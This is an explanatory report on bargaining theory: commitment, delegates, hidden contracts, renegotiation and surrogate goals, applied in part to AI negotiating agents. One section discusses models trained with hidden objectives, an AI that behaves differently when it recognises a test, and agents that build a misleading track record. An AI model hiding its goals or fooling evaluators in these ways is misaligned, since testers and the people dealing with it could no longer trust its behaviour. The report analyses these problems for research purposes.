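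People make such commitments too, but rarely. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might make them more often. An AI system could make a lasting commitment by altering its own code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe. Some systems might also be too powerful for others to punish, or might not expect to suffer from a bad reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

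Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, replied that a sensible agent would not simply give in to whoever committed first. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and the responder considers $5 each to be fair. If the other player demands $6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. In general, the responder accepts a demand for D dollars with a probability just below 5/D, which is about 56% for a demand of $9.

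Under this policy, a small disagreement about fairness causes only a small loss. In the example with two standards, player 2 would accept a demand for 0.667 about 93% of the time, so the talks would fail about 7% of the time rather than always. But when the other player demands $6, the policy gives the responder $3.33 on average, less than the $4 it would get by accepting.

As with random security patrols, a utility function alone would not produce this behaviour. The agent needs a rule for how often to refuse, and it has to follow the rule even when accepting would give it a higher payoff.

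The policy deters unfair demands only if the other side takes it into account. A player that has already committed to demanding $6 will demand it anyway, and one time in six both will get nothing. Such a player might have had a reason to commit, because if it always lowered its demands for people who refused them, others would have a reason to refuse, just as a responder who always gives in invites larger demands. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he does not know how to derive one from first principles.

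### Experiments on delegates and commitments

Laboratory evidence supports the concern about bargaining through delegates. People who bargain face to face in experiments usually reach efficient agreements, but real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, argue that this is because real negotiators usually act for someone else. They found that bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between the principals themselves.

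Delegates can still help the side that sends them. In an ultimatum game experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), players benefited from using a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, whether they were making the offer or responding to it.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding commitments without delegates. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play an ultimatum game over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new opponent each round. If the two players didn't agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. One third of the students played the ordinary game. In another third, the responder could first commit to a minimum offer, which the proposer saw. In the rest, both players could commit at the same time.

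Players who cared only about money would behave very differently in these games. In the ordinary game, the proposer would keep all 12 euros. A responder who could commit would insist on 10, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. The proposer would gain nothing by committing too, because it could wait and offer what the responder had demanded.

The responders did use their power, but cautiously. They committed to an average of about 6.4 euros, and none committed to 10. In the ordinary game, by contrast, seven proposers demanded 10 euros or more for themselves, on 39 occasions in total. The table shows the estimated payoffs in the final round, in euros:

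| Who could commit | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.91 | 3.63 |
| The responder | 5.73 | 5.94 |
| Both | 6.12 | 6.05 |

Commitment helped the responders without significantly hurting the proposers, because the players reached agreement more often. By the final round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and about 26 points more likely when both players could. According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but its results show no significant difference over all 16 rounds.

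When both players could commit, the risk of incompatible demands almost disappeared with practice. Nearly all players eventually committed to 5 or 6 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a general dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain this on its own, because proposers in the ordinary game asked for much more. They find the results fit two other explanations better. People may treat a modest commitment as a kindness and return it, or they may care whether both sides have similar opportunities.

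The players could have disagreed about what was fair. An equal division of the money gives each player 6 euros, but the Nash solution for risk-neutral players gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5, because the proposer has 2 euros to fall back on. The players settled on the equal division after some early failures, and they had 16 rounds to learn what others would accept. Agents that make one irrevocable commitment before they meet would not have that chance.

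## When preferences are hidden, faked or renegotiated

A player's preferences influence a rival only through the rival's beliefs about them. The rival uses those beliefs to predict how the player would act, then chooses its own action accordingly. A false belief therefore has the same effect as a true one, and a preference that nobody knows about has no effect on rivals. In most of the examples so far, other players know an agent's utility function exactly (full observability). In practice, companies often keep contracts private, people hide their feelings, and contracts and feelings can change.

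### Secret contracts

In an earlier example, Column gained by visibly caring only about Row's payoff. Column could also hire a delegate who wants to play left. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

If Row can see the delegate's contract, Row plays down and Column gets 2, rather than the 1 it would get by playing for itself. If the contract is secret, this no longer works:

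1. Suppose Row believes that the delegate will play left. Row then plays down.
2. Column can now do better by secretly rewarding the delegate for playing right, which gives Column 3 instead of 2.
3. Row can work this out, so it expects right and plays up. Each player gets 1, as if there were no delegate.

Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain conditions, secret contracts cannot serve as commitments, because the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that this is a severe problem for the theory of managers' bonuses in a duopoly, which assumes that rivals know the contracts.

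Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent feel the same way about income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that the principal included for other reasons may also commit the agent. For example, a company might have to guarantee a cautious sales agent a minimum income, which makes the agent less eager to close a deal. A buyer who knows that such agents usually insist on a guarantee can predict this without reading the contract.

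Rivals may also have some chance of finding out what a contract contains. Suppose Row sees the delegate's contract with probability p and otherwise has to guess. When Row sees it, Column gets 2 from a delegate who plays left and 1 from a delegate who plays right. When Row does not see it, Column gets 1 less from left than from right whatever Row does (0 rather than 1 against up, and 2 rather than 3 against down). Column should therefore choose the delegate who plays left if p is above one half. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that the benefits of delegation depend on the probability that others will observe it, on whether the game may be repeated, and on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions.

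In this example, Row either sees the contract clearly or does not see it at all. A rival who always gets a slightly unreliable report can be harder to influence. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, cites a 1995 result by Kyle Bagwell that even slight noise in what a follower observes can destroy the value of moving first. In the market from the first section, the leading firm produced 6 and the follower responded with 3. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will produce 6 but receives a report of 4.5. If such errors are possible, the follower will dismiss the report as a mistake and still produce 3. The leader can then gain by actually cutting its output to 4.5, so the follower was wrong to be certain of 6. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 4, as if they had moved at the same time.

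### When a secret contract still commits

Secrecy weakens delegation less when the rival moves first and the delegate responds. Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with an ultimatum game in which the proposer can make a low or a high offer. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder playing for itself would accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

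Now suppose the responder can hire a delegate at a total cost of $1. A "weak" contract rewards the delegate for accepting any offer. A "tough" contract rewards it for accepting the high offer and rejecting the low one. The proposer can see whether it faces a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

If the proposer expects a tough delegate, it makes the high offer and the responder gets $4 after paying for the delegate. The responder has no reason to switch secretly to the weak contract, because both kinds of delegate accept the high offer. In the simultaneous game above, the delegate's unusual preference made it play left, so Column would have gained by dropping it. Here, the tough delegate's preference would affect its choice only after a low offer, and the proposer doesn't make one.

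Koçkesen and Ok prove a general version of this result for games in which players move in turn and can see all earlier moves. If delegation is cheap enough, a secret contract can support any Nash equilibrium payoff that is at least as high for the principal as what it would get by playing for itself, as long as the other player always acts rationally. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both players can sign contracts. Koçkesen and Ok find that in markets where one firm chooses its quantity first, the leader has no reason to delegate, but the follower usually does.

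There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody. It survives if the proposer would see at least a one-in-five chance that an unexpected delegate is weak, because a low offer then brings the proposer at least $1 on average. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this belief is unreasonable. A responder with a weak delegate would get the low offer and have nothing left after paying $1 for the delegate, so it would have done better to play for itself. A proposer who sees a delegate should therefore conclude that the delegate is tough.

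People in experiments have not reasoned this way. Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders in the ultimatum game got a smaller share when they used delegates whose contracts were hidden, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing than its principal to accept a poor offer. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment allowed different contracts from those in their model, so it did not test their theory directly. The experiment still shows that hiring a delegate can make proposers expect less resistance to a poor offer, when the principal intended the opposite.

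### Renegotiation

A contract that everyone can see may still fail if the principal and delegate can change it later. Suppose the proposer makes the low offer to a tough delegate. Under the contract, the delegate will reject it and the responder will get nothing. The responder and delegate would both be better off if they dropped the contract, accepted the offer and shared the $1. A proposer who expects them to do so will make the low offer, so the contract is useless. Koçkesen and Ok note that if renegotiation is free and the principal and delegate always have the same information, delegation has no commitment power, whether or not outsiders can see the contract.

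Making renegotiation costly can restore the threat. If a new contract costs at least $1 to write, the responder and its delegate gain nothing by writing one after a low offer. Delay can have a similar effect. Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. This weakens the commitment but doesn't eliminate it, because renegotiating takes time. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains by delegating. The gains are smaller in markets where buyers and sellers can find other partners more efficiently.

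Missing information can also protect a contract. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) describes an ultimatum game in which the responder plays for itself but first signs a contract with a third party. Suppose the responder gets 1 from accepting a low offer, 3 from accepting a high one and 0 from rejecting either. It agrees to pay the third party 1 whenever it accepts an offer. Accepting a low offer now leaves it with 0, the same as rejecting, so it is willing to reject. Accepting a high offer still leaves it with 2. The proposer therefore makes the high offer.

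If the proposer makes a low offer anyway, the responder would like to reduce the payment to 0.5 and accept. Both parties to the contract would gain 0.5. But the third party cannot see the offer, and a responder with a high offer could make the same request to save money. The third party therefore refuses, and the threat remains credible. This protection fails in another example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, where the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. There, renegotiation removes the commitment even though the third party cannot see the first move.

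A genuine taste can be harder to renegotiate than a contract. In the opening case of this report, the manager's enjoyment of a price war was worth 5. If the rival entered anyway, the manager would value fighting at 6 and sharing the market at 4, while the owner would gain 3 from sharing. Assuming the manager values money as the owner does, the owner could pay the manager 2.5 to share, and both would be better off. If the enjoyment were worth 7, the manager would need at least 4 to give up the fight, which is more than the owner would gain. The threat would then survive renegotiation, though the owner might still dismiss the manager.

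### Not knowing who will keep a promise

Rivals may know what a player has promised but not how tempted the player will be to break it. Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. The investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or defaults. After a default, a court gives the borrower's assets to the investor, so a borrower with more assets loses more by defaulting and can make larger promises.

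Each unit of investment is worth 2 to the borrower in this example. If the investor knows that a borrower has assets of 0.75, the borrower can offer 50% interest, receive 0.5 and earn 0.25 after repaying. A borrower with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20%, which attracts 0.2 and earns the borrower 0.16.

If the investor cannot see the borrowers' assets, these offers are no longer stable. The poorer borrower could copy the 50% offer, receive 0.5 and default, which would earn it 0.76. Any offer that brought the richer borrower more money would attract the poorer one too. Li proves that both end up earning 0.16, as if both were known to have the smaller assets. The proof assumes that the investor does not attribute an unexpected offer to a borrower who could only lose by making it. Without that assumption, there can be equilibria in which both borrowers make the same offer and only the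 richer one repays.

### Evolution as a test of observability

Evolutionary models also test how much commitment depends on observability, because nobody in them designs a preference or promises to keep it. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. These payoffs correspond to the true payoffs in a preference game. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reports that researchers have used this approach to explain altruism, spite and reciprocity.

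Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) compared what happens when players can always, never or sometimes observe each other's preferences. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how the cases differ. Suppose that everyone in a large population wants to match the other player's action, and that they all cooperate, getting 3 each. Then a few selfish newcomers arrive who always defect.

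If players can observe preferences, the others recognise the newcomers and defect against them, so the newcomers get only 1 and die out. Mutual defection, by contrast, is unstable, because newcomers could defect against everyone else but cooperate when they recognise one another. They would do as well as the others in most matches and get 3 instead of 1 when they meet each other. Biologists and economists call this the "secret handshake". Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are observable, only efficient outcomes can be stable.

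If players cannot observe preferences, the selfish newcomers spread because they get 5 from cooperators who mistake them for fellow cooperators. Stable outcomes must then be Nash equilibria of the game with material payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, in which any player would lose by changing only its own action, is stable. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is strict.

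Now suppose each player recognises the other's preferences with probability p. A selfish newcomer gets 1 when a cooperator recognises it and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4p. This is more than 3 when p is below one half. Cooperation can therefore resist selfish newcomers without perfect observability, provided players recognise each other's preferences at least half the time.

Mutual defection can be unstable even if p is small. Suppose some newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes, and cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer (a "secret handshake"). If two newcomers meet and each has an independent 10% chance of recognising the other, there is a 1% chance that both cooperate, an 18% chance that only one does, and an 81% chance that both defect. On average, each gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.29. All other matches give each player 1, so the newcomers have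 an advantage. Neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation is therefore stable at p = 0.1, since selfish newcomers can upset mutual cooperation.

Dekel and colleagues found that their other results for actions chosen without randomising still hold when observability is almost perfect or almost absent, except that a small chance of recognition can upset an inefficient strict equilibrium. But the same handshake would fail among hare hunters in the Stag Hunt if p were 0.1, because a newcomer who hunted stag would usually do so alone. Two newcomers who met would get 2.74 each on average, compared with 3 for everyone else.

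### Mimics and deception

These models treat players' ability to observe each other's preferences as fixed, but players who benefit from seeming trustworthy have a reason to imitate the signs of trustworthiness. Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. A mimic signals that it likes to cooperate and then defects, so it benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself.

Frank's example of people who blush when they lie shows how mimics can undermine a signal. In the version used earlier, an honest partner earns 2 and a thief earns 3, while the investor gains 2 from the honest partner and loses 1 to the thief. If some thieves learn to show the same signs of conscience as honest people, the investor will still deal with people who show them as long as fewer than two thirds of those people are thieves. Because the thieves earn more than the honest partners, they will tend to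 multiply until they reach two thirds of the group, at which point the signs no longer help anyone.

Heller and Mohlin therefore let deception and its detection evolve together with preferences. Each player in their model has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level reduces the player's fitness more, but gives the player a chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent. A successful deceiver sees exactly what the opponent wants and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When deception fails, or when the players are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

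If players can punish an opponent by holding them below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome can be stable exactly when the gain from deviating is no larger than the effective cost of deception. The gain from deviating is the most a player could gain while everyone else keeps to the efficient action. The effective cost of deception is the cost of a higher cognitive level divided by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated players, using the level that makes this ratio smallest.

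In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose greater sophistication costs 0.5 and only one higher level is worth considering. If players at that level deceive their opponents 20% of the time, the effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which exceeds the gain from defecting, so cooperation can be stable. If they succeed half the time, the effective cost is only 1, and cooperation cannot last. Mutual defection is not stable either, because it is inefficient. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by deviating when both hunt stag, so that outcome can be stable however low the effective cost of deception is.

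When everyone in a stable population takes the same action, everyone also has the lowest level of sophistication, because a greater ability to deceive would use resources without bringing any benefit. Populations can be more varied in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where sophisticated players can beat simpler ones but the resources they use to be sophisticated cancel out their winnings.

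Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the assumption that players see each other's preferences perfectly when nobody deceives anyone. This assumption allows less mimicry than Samuelson's objection does. A mimic who could fool equally sophisticated players would be harder to keep out.

Partner choice offers some protection without anyone having to read preferences. Suppose that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma stay together but leave anyone who defects. A defector gets 5 from each new partner, but if it then spends a round earning nothing while it looks for another, it averages only 2.5 per round, less than the 3 that cooperators get by staying together. If the defector could find a new partner at once, it would get 5 every round, so leaving punishes defectors only if finding new partners takes time.

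Players may also meet others like themselves more often than by chance, for example because they live near relatives. Heller and Mohlin cite research showing that this can let preferences that differ from material payoffs evolve even when nobody can observe them. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A few defectors among unconditional cooperators then get 5 − 4r on average, so they gain no advantage if r is at least one half.

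### Observing an AI agent's preferences

An AI agent that negotiates for someone faces the same problem as the tough delegate, because its preferences help its principal only if the other side believes it has them. A surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to redirect threats towards something the principal does not care about, also helps only if the other side believes the agent has it. The other side could look for evidence of the agent's preferences in its instructions, code, behaviour in tests or past dealings.

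A principal could publish the instructions it gives its agent, such as an order to reject any offer below $5. Others would then know what the principal claims to have asked for, but not whether the published text is complete, whether the agent will follow it, or what other tendencies the agent acquired in training. In the persuasion experiments by Shen and colleagues (2026), participants talked to a model with a hidden aim, so people dealing with an AI agent cannot assume that it will reveal what its principal wants.

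Instructions are also easy to change. A principal who can rewrite them in seconds, at almost no cost, is close to the case in which renegotiation removes all commitment. Published instructions would be more convincing if a third party ran the agent and prevented the principal from changing them during the negotiation. The third party would also have to stop the principal from dismissing the agent and accepting the offer directly.

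**Source code.** Reading an agent's code could in principle reveal how it would respond to any offer, including offers nobody will make. Game theorists have studied programs that can read one another before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies will then cooperate, and neither principal gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would defect against it. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

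This is much harder with a language model, because its behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers acquired in training, and nobody can simply read its goals from them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not.

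The experiment shows that inspection can reveal a goal that an agent does not disclose. But a rival in a negotiation would usually have limited access, like the fourth team, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their models' internals private. Even with full access, a rival would need proof that the model it inspected is the one it will face.

**Behavioural tests.** A rival or an independent tester could present an agent with low offers and see whether it rejects them. Testers can do more with an AI agent than with a person, because they can put a copy of it in situations that would never arise if its threat succeeded. But a test can cover only some of the situations the agent might face. If language models lack stable preferences, an agent that rejects a low offer in one test might also accept the same offer worded differently.

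An agent that recognises a test can also behave differently when the stakes are real. An agent built to bluff would reject low offers in a test and accept them in a real negotiation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

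That figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not whether it changed its behaviour as a result. It does show how little a test might reveal about an agent that wanted to mislead its testers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents are tough and always pass the test. The other half are bluffing, and they suspect a test 96% of the time, pass when they do and fail otherwise. An agent that passes is then tough with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.96), or about 51%, so a rival should be barely more confident that it is tough than before the test.

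An agent's track record in real negotiations provides evidence of its preferences that is harder to fake, because the agent gives up real money when it rejects a real offer. Rivals do not need to know the agent's utility function if they can learn from how it plays, as the learning agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's model do. Many copies of one AI agent negotiating at the same time can build up a record much faster than a person could.

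An agent's good record can still mislead. An agent that passes up a gain of 2 in each of 20 small deals gives up 40, which is worthwhile if the trust it earns lets it take 50 in the next deal. A record also contains little evidence about threats that worked, since nobody tested them. The record may also no longer apply after the developer updates the model or the principal gives it new instructions.

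Independent certificates could combine these kinds of evidence, much as credit ratings do for borrowers. Li finds that in the lending model, public information helps only if it rules out the least reliable type. A rating that sorts borrowers into bands lets each one borrow on terms suited to the least reliable borrower in its band. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a certificate would earn an agent only as much trust as the least trustworthy agent able to obtain it deserves. A certificate that bluffing agents could obtain by recognising the test would therefore help honest agents very little.

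## Surrogate goals that make threats less harmful

When two sides misjudge each other, a threat can fail, and the threatener may then carry it out. A surrogate goal (the extra goal given to a delegate, mentioned in the previous section) reduces the damage by giving threateners a target that the principal does not care about.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, trace the idea to a 2017 proposal by Tobias Baumann. In their example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.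 The agent is as likely as before to give in, but if Alice carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

### What the principal saves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the market would cost Bob 60 and the advertisements would cost him 120. Alice carries out half of the threats that fail, so refusing costs Bob 60 on average, the same as giving in. The agent gives in 70% of the time.

| What happens | Probability | Bob's loss if Alice threatens advertisements | Bob's loss if Alice threatens to burn money |
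|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | 70% | 60 | 60 |
| The agent refuses and Alice backs down | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 15% | 120 | 0 |
| Average | | 60 | 42 |

The average loss is 60 in both cases under the agent's assigned utility, which is why the agent gives in equally often. Alice wins the same concessions and spends $100 in the same 15% of cases, so she has no reason to object. Bob still loses 42 on average because a surrogate goal does not stop extortion. The surrogate goal would not reduce his loss at all if the agent always gave in.

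Bob has to leave the decision to the agent, because he would not give up anything himself to stop Alice from burning her own money. If Alice knew he was in charge, she would go back to threatening him with advertisements.

A surrogate goal works only under three conditions:

1. **Equal cost.** The new threat must not cost Alice more than the old one. If she had to burn $200 to have the same effect on the agent as $100 of advertisements, she would stick to advertisements.
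2. **Equal response.** The agent must give in to both threats equally often. If it resists the new threat more, Alice will prefer the old one. If it always gives in to the new threat, Bob's average loss goes back up to 60, and Alice has more reason to make threats.
3. **Credibility.** Alice must believe that the agent really cares about the burned money, so Bob faces the problems of proof described in the previous section.

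Even then, Alice is only indifferent between the two threats and might still choose advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens advertisements anyway, the agent might behave in a way Bob does not want.

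Bob has other ways to deal with threats, but they have drawbacks that surrogate goals avoid. If he commits his agent never to give in, Alice is worse off. If he pays Alice to leave him alone, he has to estimate what she could have gained by threatening him, which he does not need to do with a surrogate goal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off no matter how the original game would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; journal version 2022) develops the general theory.

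Their main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army or send only its leader, and each can demand the desert or refrain.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
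| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with either armed option than with either unarmed one, whatever the other does, so both arm. Each then wants to demand the desert if the other refrains, and to refrain if the other demands it. If both demand it, they go to war and get −3 each.

The countries may be unable to agree on a particular compromise. If each expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2, but no outcome gives both more than 1.

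Suppose that each parliament has appointed a commission to play the game for it. The parliaments can agree to give their commissions new instructions. Each commission may now choose only between the two options without an army, and it must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. The commissions therefore act on these payoffs:

| | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|
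| **Leader, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed part of the original game, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, the countries' true payoffs are 1 each instead of −3.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. In the original game, this leads to war one time in 16 and gives each country 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise the average to 1. The countries do not have to agree on these probabilities, or even know them, because the agreement makes a clash better for both and leaves every other result the same.

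Each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

To state the definition formally, let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play game G. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty, for every player i,

where uᵢ is the player's true payoff. To show that a change meets this definition, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about delegates:

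- Delegates never use an action that is worse than some other action whatever the others do, and removing such actions does not affect how they play.
- Delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

Sometimes only one player has to change its delegate. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and each also chooses between two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing, which makes guarding unnecessary. But this alone might change which project the robots choose and leave the second owner worse off. The first owner therefore also gives its robot a new utility function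 that makes the choice of project look the same as before.

Finding such changes can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under their assumptions is NP-complete, which makes it NP-hard, like finding the cheapest promises. Deciding this becomes much easier if the players can create new actions that lead to any combination of payoffs possible in the original game.

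### Would delegates play both games alike?

The second assumption is less likely to hold than the first. Commissioners who would hesitate to start a war might demand the desert more readily when a clash would cost them only a bonus. To prevent this, the parliaments would have to make the commissioners dislike losing the bonus exactly as much as they dislike war.

If the commissions do play differently, one country may end up worse off. Suppose both commissions would have refrained in the original game, for a payoff of 1 each. If Bobbesia's commission becomes bolder under the new instructions, Bobbesia gets 2 and Aliceland gets 0, so the change is no longer safe for Aliceland. Their joint payoff still cannot fall, because it is always 2 in the new game and never more than 2 in the original.

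The same concern applies to surrogate goals. An agent may be more willing to refuse if it knows that burned money does its principal no harm. The language-model tests described below were designed partly around this possibility.

### Would each player agree to take part?

A player may also worry that making conflict less harmful will encourage the other side to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when each player would choose to take part. In its model, the players submit computer programs that can read one another's code, as in the program equilibria from the previous section.

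In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. If the assistants choose the same time slot, the principals get 3 and 1 for slot 1, 1 and 3 for slot 2, and 1 each for slot 3. If they choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0.

Suppose each principal expects the other's program to ask for its favourite slot but yield to a program that always insists. Then both submit programs that always insist, and the principals fail to meet.

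The first principal could keep this program as a default and add a fallback that takes slot 3 if the defaults clash and the other program has the same fallback. Otherwise, the default applies. The fallback therefore seems to matter only when the meeting would fail without it, and it then gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players lose nothing by adding a fallback if they are certain that others will not punish them for it. No punishment here means that a program without the same fallback responds to the new program as it would have responded to the default alone.

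How reasonable this is depends on how much the fallback is worth to the principals. If the fallback is slot 3, a second principal who would otherwise have accepted slot 1 gains nothing by insisting on slot 2, because it gets 1 either way. If the fallback is a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, it is worth 2 to each principal on average. By insisting, the second principal then gets 2 rather than 1, and the first principal gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had without the fallback.

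Players may also disagree about which fallback to use, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of results it would accept, which can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient result from the overlap. Under assumptions similar to the one above, players are always willing to accept enough fallbacks to guarantee each of them at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each principal.

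The forum post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* applies this result to two countries that can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. The result guarantees each country at least 0, what it would get by giving up the whole territory. This rules out the worst wars, but the countries may still waste the 100 they could have shared. The result requires them to commit at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and see each other's commitments perfectly.

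### Token games

Changing a delegate's utility function convinces others only if they can see how the delegate makes decisions. This may be impossible when the people with something at stake make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching what the players do.

The simplest such promise is to avoid certain actions. In one example, Alice is a lawyer negotiating a contract with Bob. She would normally add loopholes in her own favour, so Bob insists on a simple contract that leaves less room for them. If Alice publicly promises not to add loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. In the example, this raises both of their payoffs by exactly 1 for every combination of demands they might make, so they have no reason to change their demands.

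Other improvements use a token game, in which the players write down their choices and reveal them at the same time. The choices have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do in the real game after each combination of choices.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that claim the same part of a seaway. Each can back its claim with an announcement or with its navy.

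| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| The first announces, the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game, so the two games have the same structure. Every payoff rises or stays the same.

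The extra value comes from actions that the countries would not normally take. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's part. This is never a good choice for a country acting alone, but if both do it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries draw lots so that the first gets 8 two thirds of the time and the second gets 8 one third of the time.

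When both countries choose the navy in the token game, they draw lots between both announcing and both sending their navies, which gives each an average payoff of −4. They could agree to always avoid the clash, but then they would have less to fear from choosing the navy. In the Demand Game, the commissions can treat a harmless clash as if it were a war because the parliaments have changed their utility functions. Countries in a token game act on their true payoffs, so a clash must still hurt them to discourage them from choosing the navy.

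### Burned money, transfers and outside bettors

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games so that players can also commit to burning money, paying one another, or paying someone outside the game.

One of their examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Here Column can also concede:

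| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column would never concede on its own, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can use payments to share this gain:

| Choices in the token game (Row, Column) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
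|---|---|---|---|
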